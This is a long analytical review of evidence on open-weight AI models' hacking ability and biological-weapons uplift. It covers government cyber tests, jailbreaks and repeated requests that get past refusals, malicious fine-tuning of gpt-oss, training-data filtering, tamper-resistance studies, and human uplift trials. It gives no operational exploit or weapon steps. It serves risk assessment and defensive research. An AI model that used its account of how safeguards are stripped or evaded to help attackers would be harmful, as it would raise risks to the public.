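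The Firefox result is hard to reconcile with the July ExploitBench scores, in which the best open-weight model could not complete any full takeovers. One likely reason is that GLM-5.3 is better at hacking than GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. Epoch's team may also have run its model for longer, since CAISI stopped GLM-5.2 after 300 messages on each flaw. The browsers and goals were different too, and a web page can steal files without gaining full control of a computer.

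### What refusals and prices add to an attacker's difficulties

GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests for hacking help that CAISI sent it. CAISI then tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. These helped little, and the best one tended to make the answers less detailed.

The same model never refused when CAISI asked it to build exploits on ten ExploitBench tasks, most likely because those tasks looked like ordinary technical work. Criminals have no reason to state a malicious purpose, so the ExploitBench result is the better guide to how much the model's refusals would hinder them.

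Later tests gave similar results. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to build exploits or attack the practice network, and AISI reported no refusals from Kimi K3.1 Pro. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused AISI's short tasks, mainly those that involved reverse-engineering programs, but it complied after the testers repeated the request a few times. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with Z.ai's refusal training still in place, so the results show the least help that an attacker could expect.

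The lack of refusals also helps defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk, replied that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot.

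Safeguards also complicate the comparison between open-weight and closed models. In the British and American assessments of 2026, testers used closed models with their outer safeguards switched off to measure everything the models could do. The public cannot get those versions, so the lag reflects the difference in the models' abilities, not in how much help a criminal could get from them. A criminal might get more help from Kimi K3.1 Pro than from a more capable Claude model with its safeguards on.

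Price is not a major obstacle either. AISI estimates that a full attempt at The Last Ones, using 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. AISI also compared pairs of models on the cost of short tasks that both solved every time, which is fairer because both models completed the work.

| Open-weight model | Cost per task | Closed model | Cost per task |
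|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.28 | Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 |

An attacker could run V4 Pro on about 45 such tasks for the price of one with Opus 4.5. The saving matters little for tasks that V4 Pro cannot do, but would make it much cheaper to try easy attacks on many targets. AISI based the figures on the developers' advertised prices, and used other hosting companies for the open-weight models, so actual costs may differ.

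Faisal puts the cost of a successful run with Kimi K3.1 Pro at about $42. If that figure excludes failed attempts on Doing Life, and those attempts cost about the same, an attacker with a 30% success rate would spend about $140 per success.

### Whether testers get the most out of open-weight models

Some security practitioners think these tests make open-weight models look weaker than they are, because models differ in how they work best. In their experience, GLM-5.2 is good at security research but gets worse when its working text is very long, and Kimi K3 uses so many tokens that it may run out before showing everything it can do. A skilled attacker would adjust the software around the model to suit it, which AISI did not do.

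The critics also say that a limit of 100 million tokens is less generous than it sounds. A model working as an agent repeatedly rereads its earlier notes and results, which can use up most of the limit. In some of its tests, CAISI adjusts for this by counting each token the model writes in full but each token it rereads at only 2%. If a model reads 98 million tokens, of which three million are new to it, and writes two million, the total is 100 million by simple counting but fewer than five million by CAISI's method.

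There is good evidence that this is not the whole explanation. When AISI raised the limit on its short tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million and used all 96 tasks, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11, whereas a model limited only by tokens would have kept advancing until it ran out. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 with Z.ai's recommended settings and checked its installation by reproducing two of Z.ai's own benchmark scores.

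The criticism is more persuasive for Kimi K3. The British and American testers could run only some of their usual tests because of how the model was hosted, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability is based only on ExploitBench. The possible error is also large compared with the lag. In the Lyptus study, giving GPT-5.3 Codex five times as many tokens had about the same effect as ten months of progress. Closed models would benefit from larger limits too, so raising the limit for every model might not narrow the gap. But a defender who wants to know what Kimi K3 can do has reason to treat step 17 as a minimum.

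### The closed frontier in December 2026

By the end of 2026, the best closed models could break into much harder targets. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a practice network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted attack route. With their safeguards off, both OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had failed in every attempt. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, so the result does not mean that they could break into any well-defended company.

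Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed Zero Energy. So the best open-weight model could sometimes get past basic defences, while the best closed models could find their own way through a network that its builders had tried to secure. This is a large difference in ability, even if the open-weight model is only a few months behind.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's results suggest that at least one open-weight model has repeated the jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in the spring. GPT-6 Astra was already on Epoch's general index in October, so a lag of four to seven months would put an open-weight model of similar hacking ability between February and May 2027. This estimate is rough at best because it assumes that developers will keep publishing the weights of their strongest models and that the next jump will be no harder to copy than the last.

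## Fine-tuning experiments on safeguards and filtered knowledge

The government testers ran open-weight models largely as developers had published them. An attacker can retrain a downloaded model before using it, so a test of the released version can understate the danger. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is an extreme example. The released model scored zero on long questions about the stages of making a biological weapon because it refused to answer. After OpenAI's researchers trained it to comply and to do better at biology, it scored above their human expert baseline of about 20%.

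Retraining can remove a model's refusals and can also make the model more skilled. Removing refusals takes little fine-tuning. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) reviewed earlier attempts to make safeguards survive retraining and found that fine-tuning consistently undid them within several hundred steps. A step is one adjustment of the weights, made after the model processes a small batch of examples. Many attackers can skip the fine-tuning by downloading an "uncensored" copy from Hugging Face. Adding skill is harder because it requires suitable examples, computing power and some expertise.

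### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tested how dangerous an attacker could make the larger of the two models. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe their method, which they call malicious fine-tuning, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, specialised data and at least $1 million for computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they fine-tuned the model with OpenAI's most effective internal reinforcement learning methods.

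Wallace and colleagues worked on biology and cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI tracks, because they thought gpt-oss was far from dangerous there and that a little more training would not change that. They judged risk against the level OpenAI calls "High", which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below High in both domains, so a retrained gpt-oss that stayed below o3 would presumably be below High too. For biology, they also compared gpt-oss with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

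The biology version of gpt-oss was trained to search the web while reasoning and to answer specialist questions. The table shows its results on four tests, alongside expert scores from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) and from the paper.

| Test | Expert score | Retrained gpt-oss against experts | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions on biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below |
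| Tacit knowledge (things specialists know but rarely write down) | 63% for a strong individual; 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two | One point above |
| ProtocolQA, finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% for the median expert | Below | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench, finding errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% for a strong individual | Below | Below |

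The one-point lead over o3 means little. The model card covers the final version of gpt-oss, rather than the nearly finished one in the paper, and shows o3 ahead on that test too. The difference in gpt-oss's performance across tasks is more informative. It did well at answering questions from text but badly at working out why an experiment had failed, a skill that a novice in a laboratory would need.

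The retrained gpt-oss generally scored higher than the other open-weight models, but not by much. It was about level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and slightly ahead of DeepSeek on ProtocolQA. On the long questions, its differences from all three other models were within the margin of error. It was clearly better only on TroubleshootingBench. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four more tests. The retrained model averaged about the same as o3 on these, and three to five points more than DeepSeek with web access.

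Wallace and colleagues retrained their own model, gpt-oss, but not the competing models, so they measured the worst case only for gpt-oss. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added to what people could already download.

### Why hacking practice barely helped

For cybersecurity, the researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag exercises, then tested it on professional-level exercises it had not trained on. It scored three percentage points below o3, and its improvement over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. On five simulated networks, every model scored 0% without hints.

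Ending refusals and adding web search produced much of the gain in biology, but they did little on the hacking tests. The original gpt-oss never refused those tests. The retrained model did not use its browser in 74% of attempts, and what it found online helped only 4% of the time. Most of its failures came from wasting time on slow commands, mishandling its tools, or abandoning promising approaches too early, and had little to do with security knowledge.

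An attacker might instead let the model try again and again. Wallace and colleagues estimated the effect by fitting this formula to the scores:

**share solved within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)**

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α shows how much each new attempt differs from the last. If attempts are independent, α is 1, and a model with p at 10% would solve 75% of tasks within 14 attempts. If the model tends to repeat its mistakes and α is 0.5, it would need 174. For gpt-oss on the professional exercises, the fitted curve reached 75% at 367 attempts. An attacker searching public source code for flaws could make that many attempts, but hundreds of failed attempts on a company's live network would probably attract attention.

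Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available, without significantly advancing them. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

### What the outside reviewers criticised

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method. These outside reviewers made 22 recommendations, and according to the model card OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 marked as urgent. It rejected an urgent recommendation to use stronger supporting software in every test, saying that partial trials had shown little benefit.

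In its own account, METR (2025) complained mainly that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for deciding that a model is High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. The criteria matter because o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA. The decision could therefore depend heavily on that one test, and an early version of it had overestimated performance. Another urgent recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it represents real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because no other test gave the same information. Outsiders can check the claim that gpt-oss scored below o3, but not how far either model was from High.

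The review was also narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was wise. The review did not cover attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. For example, METR says a biology start-up could retrain the model extensively for its own work and publish the result, which others could then misuse without paying for the training. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had it remove a reference to an earlier draft of the study, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

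### How much of the result still holds

The gpt-oss finding was reasonable for August 2025, but it is weak evidence about the open-weight models of late 2026, because the best of them are no longer weaker than o3. By April 2026, Kimi K2.6's score on Epoch AI's general index was not clearly different from that of GPT-5, which is newer than o3. This removes the main reason to think that a retrained Kimi would not reach High in biology, though it does not prove that it would, because general ability is an imperfect guide to ability in biology. OpenAI had already begun treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as High in biology a month before it released gpt-oss.

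The hacking result is even more out of date. In 2025, no model in the study could complete an attack on a simulated network unaided, but Kimi K3.1 Pro has since broken into one with basic defences. Developers have also worked hard, for ordinary commercial reasons, to correct the weaknesses that held gpt-oss back, such as poor planning and clumsy use of tools.

GLM-5.3's hacking gains all came from post-training, which is also evidence against the idea that extra training adds little hacking skill. Z.ai is a leading developer and may have spent far more than OpenAI's hypothetical attacker. Still, the contrast suggests that practice improves a model's hacking once the model is good enough at long tasks to learn from it. Anyone assessing a strong open-weight model now would have to repeat the experiment on that model.

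Wallace and colleagues foresaw some of this, warning that even small open models might reach High if progress continued, and that many small increases could add up to the same result.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A developer that cannot stop people from retraining a model can try to ensure that it contains no dangerous knowledge for them to recover. Refusal training teaches a model not to use such knowledge but leaves it in the weights. Filtering removes the relevant documents before pretraining, so the model never learns what they contain.

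O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. One model was trained on the unfiltered text. For the others, a program first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of all documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. A milder filter sent the flagged documents in the final stage to a second program, which assessed their meaning and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

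O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, which asks multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. The standard test is seriously flawed because someone who always picks the longest of the four answers scores 46%, close to the 50% at which they had stopped training their unfiltered model. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and made a harder version in which the model judges each answer separately. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their performance in other subjects did not noticeably suffer.

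The researchers then tried to restore the filtered knowledge. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, the filtered models still showed substantial resistance to relearning it, more than ten times as much as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining. One of those methods, circuit breaking, trains a model to disrupt its internal processing of dangerous material. It soon failed when the researchers continued training on ordinary Wikipedia articles, while the filtered models' scores on the biology questions did not change.

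An attack of 10,000 steps is still modest. It took about 17 hours on two processors, or around $100 if each rented for $3 an hour. OpenAI's hypothetical attacker had at least 10,000 times as much to spend. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run a hundred steps could easily run thousands more. They expect the data to be harder to get, since the WMDP material cost its creators more than $200,000 and covers only harmless substitutes for dangerous knowledge.

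A more basic limit of filtering is that a user can supply the missing information when asking the question. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, and the filtered models did well when given a scientific abstract containing each answer. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences survived fine-tuning and supplied information together. The researchers point out that a model adds limited help in such cases, because a person who can find the right document can also read it. This is more reassuring about single facts than about tasks that require combining many documents and noticing what is missing from them.

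The amount of filtering matters too, as reducing the training data on a subject evidently has a much smaller effect than removing almost all of it. OpenAI had removed some hazardous text from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the weight of several biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way.

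It is unclear how well the *Deep Ignorance* results would apply to a frontier model. The test models were small and weaker than others of their size, and a more capable model might reconstruct a missing fact from related science. Filtering also seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as producing abusive text. It may also work poorly for hacking, which draws on programming skills that no developer wants to remove. Kimi K3.1 Pro did well on simulated attacks even though Moonshot had reportedly removed hacking data.

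### Filtering in models trained on genomes

Some open-weight models learn from genetic sequences instead of ordinary text. The developers of one, Evo 2, left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, out of its training data. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) used a set of tests called BioRiskEval to check whether this had worked in the seven-billion-parameter version of Evo 2.

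The researchers first measured perplexity, a score for how well the model predicts a sequence (lower is better). They fine-tuned Evo 2 on most of the species in a virus genus (a group of closely related species) and tested it on one they had held back. Within 50 steps, which took less than an hour on one processor, it predicted the unseen species about as well as the harmless sequences in its original training data. It did much worse when they held back a whole genus. In one virus family, 1,000 steps lowered perplexity by about 20%, but it was still higher than on harmless sequences. In a second family, 2,000 steps made no significant difference. A filter may therefore protect very little if it misses a few close relatives of a virus, and removing entire families has a better chance of working.

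The next test measured how well the model could rank mutations by their effect on a virus. A correlation of 0 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Fine-tuning raised Evo 2's average correlation from 0.034 to 0.164, about the same as ESM 2, a protein model whose developers had not filtered out these viruses. But a simple statistical readout of Evo 2's internal calculations reached about 0.16 without fine-tuning. The filtered model had apparently learned something relevant from the rest of its biological training data that the usual way of testing it did not reveal.

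A similar readout predicted how lethal influenza strains are to mice with a correlation of up to 0.46. Wei and colleagues note that this was 77% better than the same method with Llama 3.1, a language model not trained on genomes. Llama's correlation was therefore about 0.26, so more than half of the apparent skill may come from simple patterns in the data that any large model can pick up.

These results count against filtering as a safeguard, but they are only weak evidence of danger. A correlation of 0.164 is too low to be much use to anyone designing a virus, and Wei and colleagues say the model's abilities are "not readily exploitable for malicious purposes". Retraining also raised Evo 2 only to the level of ESM 2, which people could already download, so the marginal risk on this test was close to zero. Wei and colleagues tested only one filtered model, Evo 2.

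### Tamper resistance in 2026

Other researchers have tried to give finished models tamper resistance, meaning safeguards that withstand later fine-tuning. Their claims of success have often failed under outside testing. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) warned against relying too heavily on such methods. *TamperBench* (2026) cites a later observation that developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while independent attackers find that the best defences last only several hundred.

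Safeguards are hard to evaluate partly because every team chooses its own attacks and measures of success. A defence may hold against the attack its inventors had in mind but fail against a slightly different one. TamperBench is meant to fix this by applying the same nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, some with added defences. It includes harmless retraining as well as deliberate sabotage, because a company that adapts a model to its own documents may weaken the safeguards by accident. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) has since found that simple methods can still defeat these defences.

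Casper and colleagues list tamper resistance among 16 unsolved technical problems in training data, training algorithms, evaluations, deployment, and monitoring what happens to models after release. The experiments described here fall under the first three areas, which include what to filter, how to make safeguards last, and how to test a model that others will alter. Deployment and monitoring matter because even a good safeguard will sometimes fail, and developers currently have few ways to notice when it does. Casper and colleagues think progress depends on developers being open about their methods and evaluations as well as their weights. OpenAI's unpublished thresholds illustrate the need for this openness. Several developers say they filter their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had given precise details of what they removed or how they had checked the result.

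### What a failed attack can prove

An attempt to make a model dangerous gives much clearer evidence when it succeeds. One success shows that the thing is possible. A failure shows only that the methods the testers tried did not work:

**worst case over all methods ≥ worst result the testers obtained**

O'Brien and colleagues describe tests like theirs as a lower bound on the worst possible behaviour. Trying more attack methods helps, but ten failures do not show that an eleventh attempt is unlikely to succeed. They might if methods were drawn at random, but attackers look for one that works. In *Deep Ignorance*, circuit breaking limited what the models could do with supplied information and filtering slowed their relearning, but a combined attack defeated both defences.

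A failed attempt can be good evidence about what a particular kind of attacker could do. OpenAI's researchers had better tools and more experience than almost any criminal group, so if they could not bring gpt-oss up to o3's level, a typical criminal in 2025 probably couldn't either. The evidence is stronger when testers say how much they spent, show that results had stopped improving, and try the same attack on a model known to have the ability. *Deep Ignorance* includes an unfiltered model for this last comparison. The hacking half of the gpt-oss study had only o3 for comparison, so it is harder to tell whether the model was near its limit or the training was poor. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small, that their supporting software was simple, and that further pretraining on the documents OpenAI had filtered out might have added more.

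Even a well-founded result of this kind goes out of date. The weights of gpt-oss will not change, but people can combine them with better software, new training data or answers from stronger models, none of which OpenAI could test in 2025. Improvements in technique after release can close a small gap, so a developer whose retrained model falls just short of a dangerous level has much less reason for confidence than one whose model falls far short.

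## Human trials and expert studies of biological weapons risk

The retrained gpt-oss was better at answering written questions about biology than at explaining why an experiment had failed, but neither score measures what a person could do with its help. Researchers try to measure that with uplift trials. Uplift is how much better a person performs a harmful task, or a safe stand-in for one, with the model than without it. One group uses AI and the internet, and a control group uses the internet alone. Such trials have found large gains on written tasks but no clear gain in the laboratory. Nearly all of them used closed models.

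### The missing control group

The best-known early experiment on open weights had no such control group. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) asked 17 people in the Boston area to find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The researchers chose this virus because most people now have some immunity, so it would probably not spread. The participants ranged from complete beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology.

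Gopal and colleagues had participants put the same questions to two versions of Meta's Llama-2-70B and tell both that they meant to kill people. The ordinary version almost always refused. Developers had tuned the other, nicknamed "Spicy", to answer anything, and it nearly always tried to help. Participants could also look up papers online. After one to three hours, none had worked out every step needed to obtain the virus, though one came very close. Removing the refusals had cost about $200, compared with millions to train the original model. The team concluded that releasing the weights of more capable models would give more people the ability to acquire pandemic agents, "no matter how robustly safeguarded" the models were.

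A pseudonymous critic replied in an online review that nobody had attempted the task with web search alone. The experiment therefore showed that Spicy was more useful than a model that refuses to answer, but not more useful than a search engine. The critic proposed two tests for any such claim: the model must supply information that people cannot easily get elsewhere, and the lack of that information must be an obstacle to making a weapon. If the hard part is getting equipment or learning to use it, a better explanation changes little. The critic also checked the biological evidence cited in a GovAI policy paper and found that much of it traced back to an earlier classroom exercise, run by some of the same researchers, which also had no control group.

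One of Gopal's co-authors conceded that a web-search group would have made the study more rigorous, and that the study did not show that the open models of 2023 increased the risk from non-experts. But the co-author defended the claim about future models, arguing that a model is useful as a cheap expert tutor even if every fact it teaches is already public. The co-author added that anyone confident that such a tutor would not help a terrorist should also expect it not to help ordinary biology research. The critic answered that most of what a tutor explains is harmless, so a closed model with safeguards would explain it too.

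The hackathon showed that refusals obstruct people who state their purpose, and that removing them is cheap. The critic showed that there was no evidence of uplift, but this does not prove there was none. The co-author's prediction was plausible, but only trials with better models could test it. The critic's last point still seriously challenges the access claim, because keeping weights closed protects little if an attacker can get the same help from a closed model by asking innocent-sounding questions.

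### Trials of attack planning

In early 2024, RAND, an American research organisation, published the results of a controlled exercise in which 15 small teams planned a biological attack. It randomly assigned some teams to use the web alone and others to use a language model as well, and experts graded the plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a comparison of uplift studies, reports no significant difference between the two groups, with a P value of 0.64. If the models had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time. The teams' plans were unworkable with or without AI. Some teams also struggled with the models' refusals, which they would not have faced with an open-weight model altered to remove them.

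OpenAI ran a similar trial that year with a research version of GPT-4 that had weaker safeguards. Anthropic has since tested several generations of Claude. The table compares the results with those of people who had only the internet.

| Trial | Participants | Task | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Plan an attack | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students | Answer questions on creating a biological threat | Accuracy higher by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students; not significant |
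| Anthropic, 2024 | 30 experts | Questions on several kinds of weapon | No significant difference |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Small groups of novices | Plan how to acquire a biological weapon | Scores 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times with Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 33 biologists with PhD-level training | Plan a catastrophic biological scenario | 0.64 out of 1, against 0.37 without AI; significant |

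The later results are larger, as one would expect if better models help more. But the tasks, participants and marking schemes also changed, so the results cannot be read as a trend. Anthropic wrote the tests for its own models, and the 2025 result contributed to its decision to put stricter safeguards on Opus 4.

A ratio such as 2.53 also omits the starting point, so it could describe a rise from 4% to 10% or from 35% to 89%. A high score doesn't necessarily mean a plan is likely to work, because one critical mistake can make an otherwise excellent plan fail. In the 2026 trial, even the best plan was not fully workable.

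### What the virology tests measure

Testing a model alone is much cheaper than testing people. The most cited test in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virology laboratories. Each question includes a list of statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025. The best score on the text-only questions rose more than fourfold over that period, and o3 scored about twice as high as the experts.

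A moderate improvement in judging single statements can nearly double the score on this test. Suppose each question has six statements, and a person must judge all six correctly to get it right. If they judge each statement correctly 78% of the time, and the judgements are independent, they get 0.78^6, or about 23%, of the questions right. At 87% accuracy, they get about 43% right.

The test is also a poor imitation of a beginner's situation. An expert wrote each question in precise technical language and included the relevant details. A beginner may not notice that anything has gone wrong, may leave out the important detail when asking for help, and may be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one. A written test also does not measure whether someone can physically carry out the advice.

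*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) came closer to real work by testing AI agents on three computer-based tasks: designing DNA fragments, writing programs for a laboratory robot, and getting DNA orders past suppliers' safety screening. Every agent beat the median expert on all three. The agents did better where published instructions existed than where the task required new reasoning. In three experiments, a robot running programs written by OpenAI's o4-mini assembled DNA correctly. Such automation could make a novice's lack of manual skill matter less, though the novice would still need a robot and a reason to trust the program.

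### Novices working at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested whether beginners could use the models' knowledge. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one longer task each, either with AI or without it. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Participants working with AI could use several closed models from 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4.

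Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The interval is for an odds ratio, which makes the effect sound larger than the change in accuracy. Adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times, which is still a big effect. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while experts without AI scored 22%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

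The models working alone often did even better than the novices using them. On a molecular biology test, the models scored 49% alone, while the novices scored 25%. The novices evidently missed much of the models' knowledge because they asked poor questions or rejected good answers, so benchmark scores can overstate how much a model will help an inexperienced user.

AI made no clear difference on one long virology exercise, where the control group scored 58% and the AI group 53%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that most of AI's advantage disappeared because they had given every participant the main scientific paper on the subject, so nobody had to search for it. This fits the critic's argument that a model's value depends on what its user could have found anyway. The evidence is weak, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

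In the same study, nearly 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. If closed models help this readily, publishing the weights of an equally capable model adds less risk. However, the participants were answering test questions rather than stating a wish to harm anyone, and developers have since added stricter filters for biology.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

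Before 2026, the only laboratory trials were tiny. Anthropic ran one with eight people and found no evidence of uplift. Los Alamos National Laboratory gave ten employees with no laboratory experience a three-day exercise with harmless bacteria. The five with ChatGPT did somewhat better, but the groups were too small to show much.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger trial at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates, and about half were studying biological sciences. The researchers randomly chose 77 of them to have access to the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. The other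 76 had the internet but no AI. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

Participants received goals, safety training and a stocked laboratory but no instruction in how to do the work, so they had to find their own methods and choose their own materials. The main outcome was whether they completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together these represent the skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence.

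| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Growing cells, participants who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |
| A typical task, estimated from all the data | – | – | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

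A slightly smaller share of people finished with AI than without it, but too few finished for the trial to measure the effect well. The interval extends from a three-quarters reduction in the completion rate to more than two and a half times the rate without AI. The upper end would mean a rise from 6.6% to about 17%, so the trial does not rule out a gain like the ten percentage points in Righetti's calculation of expected deaths. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw in the control group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

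The secondary outcomes mostly favour AI. People with models did better on four of the five tasks and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked within the tasks. The only statistically significant difference in success rates was for growing cells among regular attenders, and one such result among several comparisons could be luck. In an analysis combining all five tasks, the probability of some benefit on a typical task was about 86%. But Hong and colleagues devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

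Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reasonably describes this as a positive trend that was not statistically significant. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks, but only weak evidence that the models didn't help them.

The design could have made AI look more or less useful than it would be to an attacker. Participants did not have to obtain equipment, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous project, so even those who finished had not shown that they could make a virus on their own. But a determined attacker would have more time and more reason to learn than the participants, who could not study outside the sessions and had only four hours of training in using language models. Four in ten participants given AI never uploaded a photograph for a model to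 examine.

### Whether bad advice or lack of skill held the novices back

Much of the debate since then has been about tacit knowledge, or practical know-how. Some saw the trial as proof that the need for it protects society from novices. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, above any single model, which suggests that watching someone do the work mattered. But the control group had YouTube too, so novices can learn some practical skills without AI or a teacher.

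In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) offered a different explanation after studying the AI group's conversations and notebooks with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND. They looked at the DNA task, in which participants first had to choose materials and a method at the computer. According to the original records, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials asked for the right ones but only 12 completed the task, so most appeared to have failed at the lab bench.

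The notebooks showed that many participants had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used suitable materials and a suitable method in their last attempt. If only those 29 could have succeeded, the success rate at the bench was 41% rather than 21%. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given wrong advice, and that 2026 models no longer made several of these mistakes and handled badly written questions better.

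This is good evidence that lack of skill was only part of the problem. It does not prove that newer models would produce more successes, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. The researchers tested the newer models' advice but did not give it to new participants. Repeating the trial with current models would be more informative than any further analysis of the old one.

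*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) found that research on the subject was young, often speculative and methodologically weak, and that the available evidence did not show an immediate risk from current models. *Contemporary AI Foundation Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey of RAND, 2025) disputed such reassurance. It argued that safety tests exaggerate the importance of tacit knowledge, since people without formal training have carried out difficult technical projects from written instructions. It also judged that three models, including the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, could accurately guide a user through making a live virus.

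Peppin and colleagues were right about the state of the evidence in 2024, and the laboratory trial has since supported their caution about test scores. Brent and McKelvey assessed what the models wrote, but, as in the hackathon, no novice followed the instructions and nobody compared the results with a web search. Their criticism of the idea that tacit knowledge is a barrier has still held up fairly well, because bad written advice was one reason that people failed. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, arguing that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills.

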